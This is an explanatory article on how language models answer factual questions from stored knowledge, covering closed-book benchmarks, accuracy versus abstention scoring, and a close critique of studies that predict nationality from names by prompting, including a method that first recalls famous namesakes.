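# Language models' zero-shot predictions from stored knowledge, and whether recalling facts first improves them

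## What a model stores and how it is asked

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks. If a user asks one about a person, a town or a past event without supplying documents or a search tool, the answer has to come from what the network retained from its training text. The answer is often right, but sometimes it is fluent and made up, and the wording doesn't show which. Since about 2019, researchers have measured how reliable such answers are, and some have tried the simple remedy of having the model write down related facts before it answers.

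### How facts end up in the weights

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it (researchers also call them parameters). To train it, engineers run enormous amounts of text through it with something missing from each passage. An algorithm compares the network's prediction with the missing words and shifts the weights slightly, so that those words become more probable next time. In most current models the missing item is always the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The model therefore assigns a whole text the probability

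p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

and training raises this number for text that people actually wrote.

Language models learn facts during training because facts help them predict text, although nothing in the training procedure refers to facts. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrate this with a sentence that places Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. A network trained to restore missing words in that sentence does better if its weights link the name to the date, and those links can later produce the date when someone asks for it. No single weight holds the year 1882, so an engineer cannot find the entry and correct it. Roberts and colleagues add that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that their model made up realistic-looking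 answers when it was unsure.

A model's parametric knowledge is the facts it holds in its weights, as opposed to text that a user supplies or a search tool finds. A closed-book question tests only parametric knowledge. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term "closed-book" by analogy with an exam for which students must memorise everything beforehand. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction without worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved questions before the real one. A test can be closed-book without being zero-shot, and vice versa. For instance, Roberts and colleagues gave their model extra training on question-and-answer pairs before testing it, so their test was closed-book but hardly zero-shot.

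### Asking for the capital of Australia

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) uses Australia's capital as an example of a fact that a model may have difficulty recalling. When asked directly, the model must name the city without writing anything else first.

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, either because the user adds a phrase such as "think step by step" or because developers trained the model to do so. Ma and Hewitt suggest that a model asked for Australia's capital might go through the major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital before arriving at Canberra. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought by default, usually called thinking, and users can switch it off in some of these models.

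Recall-then-reason specifies what the intermediate text should contain. The prompt instructs the model to write down what it has stored about Australia's large cities and its seat of government, and then to answer from those facts. An ordinary chain of thought can contain anything, including a plan for a web search that the model cannot run. With recall-then-reason, a researcher can check, edit or remove the recalled facts before the model answers.

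Both procedures could help for the same reason. The model computes each token from all the text so far, including its own output, so a sentence about a purpose-built capital changes the probabilities of the words that follow, whether or not the sentence is true.

### Early tests, 2019 to 2023

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and checked which word a model ranked first. They named the test LAMA, for Language Model Analysis. Most of the facts came from Wikidata, a public database. BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average across 41 kinds of Wikidata fact. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations, where each side can have several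 matches.

Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound, since a different wording of the same blank sometimes worked better. They also warned that scores can overstate what a model knows, since it can get a fact right merely because two names often appear together. In one of their examples, BERT-large was asked for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, which is Florence. It ranked Rome and Florence about equally, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Someone who had never heard of Conti could have produced the same list from his name.

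A year later, Roberts and colleagues tested Google's T5 on real questions instead of blanks. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion, and to 60.5% after further training on filling in blanked-out names and dates. The researchers then read 150 answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong on another set, Natural Questions, and found that only 62% were wrong. The rest were correct but worded differently, correct but missing from the answer key, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Correcting for this raised the score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%, so a closed-book score depends on the answer key as well as the model.

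*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reported that BART, another model of that generation, had trouble retaining details and answering from what it had retained. The paper proposed, among other solutions, explicitly asking models to recall relevant knowledge when answering, an early form of recall-then-reason.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that models answer questions less accurately when few training documents contain the relevant facts. For each question, they counted the documents in several models' training text that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were roughly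 ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

Kandpal and colleagues gave two reasons to think that models do worse on questions with few relevant training documents because they lack exposure, not simply because questions about obscure things are harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, whereas models do better on questions with more documents. The stronger evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of a training corpus in all, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents, so exposure does improve accuracy, at least in models of that size.

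*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) followed with PopQA, a question set generated from Wikidata to cover both famous and obscure subjects. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) later addressed why models do worse on rare facts, finding that the newest models store most of these facts but often fail to produce them when asked.

### The question sets

Most later experiments draw on five collections.

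| Set | Where the questions come from |
| --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (2017) | Quiz-league websites |
| Natural Questions (2019) | Real Google searches, with answers from Wikipedia |
| EntityQuestions (2021) | Fixed templates filled with names, many of them rare, so that the wording is easy even where the fact is not |
| SimpleQA (2024) | 4,326 short questions that human annotators wrote for OpenAI to be hard for its own models |
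| SimpleQA-Verified (2025) | 1,000 SimpleQA questions that Google researchers selected and cleaned |

SimpleQA scores are easy to misread without knowing how the questions were selected. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models' answers to it was wrong and a second annotator independently reached the same reference answer. They estimate the answer key's remaining error rate at about 3%.

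Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further faults, including 119 near-identical questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Where they had a choice, they also preferred questions that three leading models had all got wrong, so a score of 55% on this set does not mean that a model gets nearly half of ordinary questions wrong. Models score almost perfectly with search tools, so their lower scores without them reflect limits of memory.

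### Accuracy, consistency and declining to answer

People who call a model reliable may mean any of three things. Accuracy is the share of questions that it answers correctly.

Consistency is whether a model's answer stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that the more often an answer recurred, the more likely it was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. Stated confidence was a poorer guide, as every model overstated its confidence when asked for a percentage. Calderon and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a fact as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two phrasings in each direction.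 For example, a model must be able to name both the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and the club where Oasis first played.

The remaining sense is abstention, declining to answer when the fact is missing. It can make two models with similar knowledge look very different. In the results of Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. But Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6%. On the questions each model attempted, their accuracy was similar, at 54.1% for Claude and 53.8% for GPT-5. It is hard to say how many of the remaining questions Claude would have got right, since it presumably skipped the harder ones. The official score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of a model's accuracy on all questions (a) and on attempted questions (b), which gives Claude 28.3.

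Wei and colleagues concede that this mean can reward guessing, and describe an alternative that gives one point for a right answer, none for declining, and minus p for a wrong one. If a model's chance of being right is q, answering scores higher on average than declining when q > p/(1 + p). This threshold is 50% at p = 1 and 90% at p = 9.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The older question sets leave little room for improvement. In February 2026, Ma and Hewitt measured GPT-5.2 at 90.8% on TriviaQA and 57.0% on Natural Questions, where the gaps that Roberts and colleagues found in the answer key probably still lower the score.

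On SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in September 2025 with 55.3% of all questions right, but scores from that period are not directly comparable with newer ones because the method has changed. The research group Epoch AI runs the test itself, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, when the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 27 August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a three-sentence instruction that presents the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Refusals fell from 15% on average to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired its earlier scores. Much of the earlier difference between companies' models had come from how readily they guessed.

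Newer tests are meant to stay hard as models improve. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a closed-book part with questions that reflect what many users ask about, and Wikipedia supports every answer. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from right ones on a scale from −100 to 100 and does not penalise refusals, which is the p = 1 rule. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By 9 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 40, seven points ahead of the previous leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the current version and those scores are not comparable with the 40.

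Fable 5's lead came from recall. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers. In one Artificial Analysis listing, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate of wrong answers, 1%. Because the model is very small, it almost certainly achieved this by declining nearly every question it could not answer. Anthropic reports the same trade-off between Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 declines less often, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score.

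### Counting a fact that turns up once in twenty tries

All these scores give a model one attempt per question, so they don't distinguish a fact the model never produces from one it produces occasionally. That difference matters for any method that claims to improve recall. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) use it with up to 100 samples per question in *Thinking to Recall*.

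Suppose a researcher draws n answers and c of them are correct. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from the n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain no correct answer. Hence

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

with the value 1 whenever fewer than k answers are wrong. With 100 samples, 5 of them correct, pass@1 is 0.05 and pass@10 is about 0.42. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.40 here, and on average it comes out too low; the formula with combinations has no such bias. The researcher then averages the result over all the questions.

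A high pass@10 doesn't help someone who sees one answer and can't tell which of ten is right. Guessing also raises the score when there are few possible answers. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would score 0.999 at k = 10. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used only four kinds of question from EntityQuestions, all with a large range of possible answers.

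## Guessing nationality from a name by asking directly

A person's name is often enough for a rough guess at where they come from. Companies use such guesses to group their customers, and demographers use them where census records lack a nationality. A language model has to make the guess from stored knowledge, choosing from a fixed list of nationalities.

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 7,534 names, with a list of 99 nationalities to choose from. When asked directly, the model chose the right nationality 75.9% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. Of five more elaborate prompts, two did slightly better and three did worse, one by 14 percentage points.

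### Names from Wikipedia

The names come from a collection that Park, in *name2nat*, compiled from a June 2020 copy of the English Wikipedia. Park's program treated a page as a biography if its categories (topic tags) included one such as "1961 births". It took the page's title as the name and the most frequent nationality word in the categories as the label, so a page with three categories beginning "English" and one beginning "British" is labeled English.

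The result was 1.1 million names under 173 labels, very unevenly spread. The training portion has 241,772 Americans and eight Vincentians. From that portion, Inoshita dropped every label with fewer than 500 names and kept at most 800 names for each of the others. That left 75,345 names, a tenth of which became the test set. By Park's counts, 80 of the 99 remaining labels reached the cap, so each of those has about 80 names in the test set.

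The labelling rule leaves odd gaps in the list of nationalities. The labels "Serb", "Turk" and "Dane" fell below the threshold because they matched only a few dozen pages each, presumably because Wikipedia's categories mostly use "Serbian", "Turkish" and "Danish". Spanish and Polish are also missing, although Basque and Catalan are included. The model therefore never had to distinguish a Spaniard from a Mexican, which makes the test easier than the real task. Everyone in the collection also has a Wikipedia page, so the model may sometimes recognise the actual person.

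### Six ways of asking

The zero-shot prompt is a direct instruction, such as "Predict the most likely nationality from the given name". The few-shot prompt includes 14 solved examples, one from each region of the world. The chain-of-thought prompt has the model analyse the name's sounds, endings and origin before answering.

Of the other three strategies, self-consistency runs the model five times on the same name and takes the most frequent answer. Least-to-most prompting has the model choose one of six continents, then one of 14 regions, then a nationality. In self-reflection, the model answers, is asked whether its answer is correct and whether there are other possibilities, and can then revise it.

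Inoshita ran each strategy three times and averaged the results. Inoshita also tested the strategies on two easier versions of the task, in which the model had to name only the region or the continent. The table gives the percentage of names the model got right.

| Strategy | 99 nationalities | 14 regions | 6 continents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot (direct question) | 75.9 | 71.5 | 82.6 |
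| Few-shot | 73.0 | 69.7 | 85.4 |
| Chain of thought | 70.9 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Self-consistency | 76.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| Least-to-most | 61.9 | 66.1 | 83.2 |
| Self-reflection | 77.6 | 75.1 | 84.7 |
| SVM trained on 60,277 names | 48.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 |

The SVM (support vector machine) in the last row, an older kind of statistical classifier, judges a name by its runs of one to four letters. It was the best of the six classifiers Inoshita trained for the nationality task, but it scored 28 points below the direct question. Inoshita attributes the language model's lead to world knowledge from its training text. This is an inference from the scores, since no experiment varied what the model knew, but it fits the smaller leads on broader questions. The best prompt beat the best trained classifier by 29.5 points on nationalities but by only 6.1 on regions and 7.4 on continents, where a classifier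 can do well from spelling alone.

### Why extra steps can hurt

Least-to-most prompting did worst, and Inoshita thinks this is probably because errors in the early stages carry over to later ones. A model that picks the wrong continent for a name cannot then reach the right country. The study did not follow individual names through the stages, but the scores on the three versions of the task fit this explanation. If the runs behaved alike, about 17 of every 100 names went wrong at the continent, another 17 at the region and only 4 at the country.

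Asking only for the region worked especially badly. The model named the right region 71.5% of the time when asked for it directly, but when asked directly for a nationality, its answer lay in the right region 86.2% of the time. Inoshita calls this a ceiling effect, meaning that the nationality scores were already too high to improve much. A ceiling could explain a small gain on the easier region question, but not lower accuracy. More likely, the model did not know which countries the study had put in which region. Northern Europe contains a single nationality in this scheme, so a model that places both Norwegians and Estonians there, as the United Nations does, must get one of them wrong.

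*Follow My Lead* (2025) found something similar with logical fallacies. Three models identified the fallacy in a passage 42% to 44% of the time when they chose it directly, and about 25% of the time when they worked down through three levels of categories. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, which required all three levels to be right. But most errors arose at the second level, and the models rarely went back to change an earlier choice, though they were free to.

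Narrowing down in steps sometimes works. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports that a two-step version helped small and medium-sized models, though a wrong first step could still spoil the next one. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) found that a two-step prompt often did worse than a direct one, but matched or beat it once the models had extra training on the task. The result seems to depend largely on how reliably the model can already answer the intermediate question.

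Chain of thought lowered the score by five points, and the explanation for this is more speculative. Inoshita suggests that writing out its reasoning may commit a model to a wrong hypothesis. The follow-up paper, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), adds that the reasoning relies on spelling rules that are too coarse. For example, the ending "-ovich" marks a name as Slavic but does not separate Russian from Ukrainian or Serbian. Neither paper tests this, and the Serbian case could not have come up, because Serbian is not among the 99 labels.

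The scores give the spelling explanation some support, though. Chain of thought did as well as the direct question on continents and worse only on regions and nationalities, as one would expect if the written analysis identified the right part of the world but helped little in choosing the country. Reading the chains would settle the matter, but Inoshita reports no such analysis. The chains must also have been short, because the study limited each reply to 256 tokens.

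Chain of thought usually helps on other kinds of task. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small open models on 25 tasks. Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for one model and from 52% to 77% for the other, although direct answers did better on some tasks. Guessing nationality appears to be an exception, at least for GPT-4.1-mini. Unlike arithmetic, it has no intermediate result to work out, so the extra text can help only if it brings up something useful about the name.

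Few-shot prompting lowered the score on nationalities by three points but gave the best score on continents. Inoshita guesses that the examples biased the model towards particular name patterns. The reversal makes sense because 14 examples can cover every continent but only 14 of the 99 nationalities, though the study did not try other examples or more of them.

### Voting and second thoughts

Self-consistency took five times the computation and gained 0.4 points, no more than the difference between one run and the next. A majority vote removes only errors that vary from run to run, and most errors on this task seem to recur nearly every time. Seboe (2026), in *An analysis of ChatGPT’s performance in predicting countries and regions of origin*, gave ChatGPT-4o the same 2,515 names twice, five days apart. The model got 69.7% of the countries right in one round and 70.3% in the other. Cohen's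 kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Self-reflection gained 1.7 points, or about 130 names, and did better than the direct question on all three versions of the task. It seems to have helped with small countries that have a larger neighbour. With the direct question, the model called 29 Uruguayans Argentine and 46 Welsh people British. In Inoshita's follow-up paper, the Welsh figure with self-reflection is 32, and the Uruguayan one is no longer among the ten most common mix-ups, so it is at most 20. Asking about other possibilities may lead the model to consider Uruguay. However, neither paper reports how many wrong answers self-reflection corrected or how many right ones it made wrong.

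Researchers disagree about how far this result carries over to other tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) defines intrinsic self-correction as revision without outside feedback, which is what the model did here. It cites work from 2023 in which models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way, and argues that the effect differs between tasks. By contrast, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains, particularly on complex tasks.

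### Labels that a name cannot settle

The model's three most common mistakes on the direct question were labelling 67 English people British, 60 Tamils Indian and 46 Welsh people British. The test has about 80 names for each of these three groups, so the model was marked wrong on more than four in five of the English names for this reason alone. These answers are barely wrong, because English and Welsh people are British, and Tamils are an ethnic group whose members are mostly Indian citizens. If the marking had accepted these 173 answers, accuracy in that run would have risen from 75.7% to 78.0%, a bigger gain than any of the five elaborate prompts achieved.

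Inoshita acknowledges that nobody could score 100% on this task, but does not estimate how high a score is possible. For a guesser who has only the name to go on, the limit is easy to write down. Let p(y | x) be the share of people called x who carry the label y. The best strategy is always to pick the commonest label for the name, and over N test names its expected accuracy is

A* = (1/N) · Σᵢ max_y p(y | xᵢ)

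If the 80 English and 80 British names in the test were impossible to tell apart, the best guesser would get half of them right, and this pair of labels alone would lower the highest reachable score by about 1.1 points. The other pairs would lower it further. A model that recognises the actual person can exceed this limit because it is using more than the name.

In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) collected academics' names and labelled each with the country of the person's university. "Y. Wang" appears under 14 countries, with 56.5% of the cases in China, so guesses based only on that name can be right at most 56.5% of the time in their data. "Andrey Ivanov" appears under both Russia and Ukraine.

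GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, scored only 58.6% on these academics' names when it chose directly among 99 countries. The list of countries differs from Inoshita's, and few of the academics are famous. The labels are also noisier, because a Chinese researcher who has only published from an American university counts as American. A nationality score therefore depends heavily on whose names are tested and how they are labeled, so the 75.9% is not a general measure of how well models guess nationality from names.

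### Near misses

The language model makes fewer than half as many errors as XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that Inoshita trained on the names, but its wrong answers are only slightly more likely to be in the right region. It gave a wrong nationality for 1,831 names, and 788 of those answers, or 43%, were in the right region. XLM-RoBERTa gave 4,242 wrong answers, of which 41% were in the right region. Inoshita argues that the language model's errors are better than those of trained classifiers because 86.2% of them fall in the right region, but this misreads the figure, which includes the names that the model got right.

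Inoshita's follow-up paper interprets the same kind of figure the opposite way, treating a high share of errors within the right region as a sign that trained classifiers cannot make fine distinctions. The paper also tests a method that first recalls famous people with the same name, and presents that method's smaller share of same-region errors as a sign that the easy errors have gone. If a high share can count both for and against a model, it is weak evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

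Near misses were far more common in Seboe's test. ChatGPT-4o put 95.8% of the names in the right region and about 70% in the right country, so about 86% of its wrong countries were in the right region. Seboe made up the names by randomly combining popular first names and surnames from 63 countries, so none belonged to migrants or their children. Most errors were between countries that share a language, such as English, French or Spanish.

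Real people's names are less reliable clues to nationality. In Inoshita's test, the model guessed that Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, was Indian and that Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, was French. Both guesses are reasonable given the names, but both count as errors in the study.

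## Recalling famous namesakes before answering

In a follow-up paper, Inoshita had the model list famous people with the same name or a similar one, along with their nationalities, and a short program took the most common nationality as the answer. This namesake method got 81.7% of the 7,534 test names right. The same model got 75.9% when asked for the nationality directly, with the same 99 nationalities to choose from. The namesake method also gave the right nationality for Santokh Singh Matharu, the Kenyan whom GPT-4.1-mini had taken for an Indian.

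The idea comes from how people guess. Someone who meets the name Tanaka is likely to think of Kakuei Tanaka, a Japanese prime minister, rather than analyse the sounds. Inoshita hypothesises that language models, too, are more reliable on concrete facts about people than on rules about spelling. The scores fit that hypothesis, but everyone in the test has a Wikipedia page, so the model may simply have recalled the person in question.

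### Two lists and a count

For each name, the program sends the model two prompts at once. The first asks for real, famous people with "this exact name or a very similar name", and the second makes the same request but only for athletes and entertainers. Both allow up to four people, each with a full name and a nationality from the list of 99, and tell the model to include only people it is confident exist. Inoshita describes the first prompt as covering politicians, scientists, business leaders and historical figures, but its wording mentions none of these groups, so the model can also answer with athletes.

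The program then counts. If C(y) is the number of recalled people with nationality y, the answer is

ŷ = argmax_y C(y)

and a tie goes to the nationality that came up first. A person on both lists counts twice, which Inoshita wants, on the theory that such a person is famous in more than one field.

Suppose the name is Tomas Novak and the model recalls seven people, all invented for this example.

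| Prompt | Nationalities of the people recalled, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Famous people | Czech, Czech, Slovak |
| Athletes and entertainers | Slovak, Austrian, Czech, Slovak |

Czech and Slovak tie at three each, with one for Austrian, and the answer is Czech because it came up first. If the model had not recalled the Czech athlete, the answer would have been Slovak. A Polish Nowak would not have counted, because Polish is not among the 99 labels and the program discards any nationality not on the list.

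The method also gives second through fifth choices. Slovak and Austrian would come second and third, and another call to the model fills the last two places with countries where the name might also occur. This call cannot change the first answer.

For 17% to 18% of the names, neither prompt produced anyone. Inoshita suggests that such names are either very rare or so common that they aren't associated with anyone in particular. In these cases the program asks the model directly instead and keeps its first choice.

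A name with at least one recalled person therefore takes three calls to the model, and a name with none takes four. The average is 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 4 = 3.18 calls per name. Someone who needs only the first answer can skip the completion step, which lowers the average to 2.18 calls.

In the namesake method, the program reaches the first answer by counting from the model's list, whereas in ordinary recall-then-reason the model reasons from the list to an answer. Factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to produce, could still occur within a list, because each person's full name comes just before the nationality.

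### Guillermo Cerda

The test data list Guillermo Cerda as Mexican. Self-reflection, in which the model answers and then reconsiders, got this right, but the namesake method answered Chilean. Inoshita attributes such errors to the vote, since the right answer loses if the better-known people with a name come from another country. The paper does not list the people the model recalled for Cerda, but they plausibly included Pedro Aguirre Cerda, president of Chile from 1938 to 1941.

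Giving each recalled person an equal vote makes this worse. Someone with the exact full name counts no more than someone who shares only the surname, so even if the model had recalled the Mexican Guillermo Cerda, two Chilean Cerdas would have outvoted him. The same mechanism probably explains why the method labelled Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, and Guy Joseph Bonnet, a Haitian, as French, since the famous people who share their names may well be French.

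### How much the method gained

Inoshita's second paper reports that the namesake method scored 4.1 points higher than self-reflection, which scored 77.6%. The paper leaves out the direct question, which Inoshita had tested in the first study. The second paper's scores for the older methods match the first study's to the last digit, so they were presumably carried over. Compared with the direct question, the namesake method gained 5.8 points, or about 440 names. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points for the namesake method and 0.4 for the direct question. Voting alone cannot explain it either, since a majority vote over five ordinary answers had gained only 0.4 points.

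The gain shrinks to 2.5 points if the model has five guesses. The right nationality was among the top five for 90.2% of names with the namesake method and 87.7% with the direct question. So more than half of the improvement in first guesses came from names for which the direct question had already ranked the right country second to fifth.

The most frequent mix-ups show where the method helped. Each paper lists only its ten most common errors, so some entries in the table are upper limits.

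| Correct label, and the model's answer | Direct question | Self-reflection | Namesake method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil, answered Indian | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| English, answered British | 67 | 60 | 53 |
| Welsh, answered British | 46 | 32 | 43 |
| Uruguayan, answered Argentine | 29 | at most 20 | at most 13 |
| Belarusian, answered Russian | 25 | 22 | 16 |
| Jamaican, answered American | 24 | 23 | 14 |
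| Cuban, answered Mexican | 24 | 21 | at most 13 |
| Australian, answered American | 22 | 27 | 16 |

The first three rows hardly improve. They reflect overlapping labels, and recalling famous Welsh people does not help the model predict whether a given Wikipedia page's categories mainly use "Welsh" or "British". The values in the other rows fall by a quarter to a half or more. These rows are mostly smaller countries that share many names with a bigger one, where Inoshita expected knowledge of particular people to help. Knowledge of the test person would also help there.

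### Either list would do

Inoshita tested the method's two recall prompts by removing them separately and together. In this experiment the full method scored 81.4%, and it scored 81.2% without either one of the prompts. With both removed, which leaves a direct question, it scored 75.0%.

Removing both prompts lowers the score by 6.4 points, while removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.2. Inoshita calls this synergy, but it is the pattern expected from redundancy. If either prompt is nearly enough on its own, the score drops substantially only when both are removed.

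Synergy would mean that the two prompts together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Writing v for accuracy in percent, the usual measure is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither) = 81.4 − 81.2 − 81.2 + 75.0 = −6.0

A positive number would indicate synergy. One prompt alone adds 6.2 points, and using both adds 6.4. Either list alone gives about 97% of the combined gain, as expected, since the first prompt does not exclude athletes or entertainers.

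Even the 0.2-point loss may be chance. It amounts to 15 names, and the standard deviation between runs of the full method is about 45 names. Removing the completion step raised accuracy by 0.1 points, which must be due to randomness in the model's output because that step cannot affect the first answer.

The ablation does show that recall matters. When the model recalls nobody, the method falls back to a direct question, so the whole gain must come from the other 82% of names. If the fallback answers are as good as they would have been without recall, accuracy on that 82% rose by nearly 8 points. The result also suggests a version that uses fewer model calls, with one recall prompt and no completion step. It would need one call for most names and two for the rest, and would probably score about 81%. Inoshita did not test that combination.

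### The lead on regions

On the easier task of naming one of 14 regions, the namesake method scored 85.7% and self-reflection 75.1%. Inoshita takes this 10.6-point gap, much larger than the one for nationalities, as a sign that recall is particularly strong for regions.

However, both methods had also produced answers to the nationality question, and each nationality belongs to a region. The second paper reports how often those answers fell in the right region, and the first study gives the figure for the direct question. The table compares the two measures, in percent.

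| Method | Asked for the region | Region of the nationality it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 71.5 | 86.2 |
| Chain of thought | 69.7 | 82.8 |
| Self-consistency | 71.0 | 86.1 |
| Self-reflection | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Namesake method | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| SVM (trained classifier) | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 69.0 | 66.8 |

When the prompts asked for a country and a lookup table converted it to a region, the namesake method led self-reflection by 2.1 points instead of 10.6, so four fifths of its advantage came from how the question was asked. Every prompt did better this way, and the ordinary prompts gained 12 to 15 points.

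The last two rows support the explanation that GPT-4.1-mini did not know which countries the study had put in which region. The trained classifiers, which had learned those regions from labelled examples, did slightly better when asked for the region. The namesake method lost only 3.4 points, perhaps because a vote can still come out right when a few people are assigned to the wrong region.

Something similar must have happened with the six continents, where the namesake method scored 91.3% and self-reflection 84.7%. An answer in the right region is also on the right continent, so self-reflection's nationality answers were on the right continent at least 87.0% of the time, more often than when the model was asked for the continent directly. It is therefore better to ask a model like this one for the country and convert the answer to a region or continent.

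### Nationalities that are not very rare

Inoshita also claims that recall is robust to rare nationalities. The study sorts the 99 nationalities into three groups of 33 by their number of training examples. The namesake method's accuracy falls from 83.9% in the most frequent group to 79.6% in the least frequent, a relative drop of 5.0%, compared with 9.2% for self-reflection and 8.7% for the direct question.

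These groups barely differ in frequency. The study includes between 500 and 800 names per nationality, so the most common nationality has only 1.6 times as many names as the least common. Of the 99 nationalities, 80 have the maximum of 800 names. They make up all of the top two groups and 14 of the nationalities in the bottom group.

Yet the namesake method's accuracy falls by 3.3 points between the top and middle groups, and by only 1.0 between the middle and bottom groups. Most of the drop is therefore between groups of equal frequency, so something other than frequency must cause it. Inoshita does not say how the study divided tied nationalities.

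The claim that the method had the smallest drop of any prompt also depends on which prompts are compared. The second paper leaves out the few-shot prompt, which fell from 74.9% to 70.8% in the first study. That is a relative drop of 5.5%, and in absolute terms it is about the same as the namesake method's. The namesake method is still the better choice because it is far more accurate in every group, but its accuracy is not unusually even across groups.

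Inoshita excluded the rarest nationalities. Park's training portion has 144 Bhutanese and 66 Tuvaluans, compared with 77,159 English people. The method seems likely to struggle most with such rare nationalities, since a model that knows of few famous Tuvaluans can hardly list eight famous people with a Tuvaluan's name. Inoshita acknowledges that models' knowledge of famous people probably leans towards English-speaking and Western countries.

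Some of the method's errors probably come from the labels as well. One of its ten most common errors was answering "Australian" for 13 of the roughly 58 people labeled Guinean in the test. Many of these 13 were probably from Papua New Guinea, which is next to Australia, rather than from Guinea in West Africa. Park's program looks for nationality words in Wikipedia's categories, and "Papua New Guinean" contains "Guinean". Park's list has no separate label for Papua New Guinea, so no answer on it was right for these people, though "Australian" was at least close.

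### Recalling a namesake or the person

The main doubt about the namesake method is that the model may recall the person in the test instead of namesakes. Every test name is the title of a biography in the English Wikipedia, which GPT-4.1-mini was almost certainly trained on. The first prompt asks for real people with exactly this name, so the best possible reply is the person in the test. If the model gives that person, the nationality comes from the biography and not from an inference about namesakes.

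Inoshita does not discuss this possibility, and there appears to be no published critique of the paper. The objection is an inference from the data and examples, and no experiment has tested it.

Recognition could explain the result even if it were uncommon. The method got about 1,880 names wrong without recall and about 480 fewer wrong with it. Recognition would account for that improvement if the recall prompts led the model to recognise one in four of the people it would otherwise have missed, and those correct answers weren't then outvoted. This is plausible for minor biographies. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM answered about a quarter of quiz questions correctly when only about ten training documents mentioned both subject and answer.

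Inoshita lists eight names that the namesake method got right and self-reflection got wrong. Several are hard to explain without recognition:

- Santokh Singh Matharu is a Sikh name, and most famous people with similar names are Indian. Nothing in the name suggests Kenya.
- Carina Damm has a German surname, and self-reflection answered German. The method answered Brazilian. Damm is a Brazilian mixed martial arts fighter, the kind of person the second prompt asks for.
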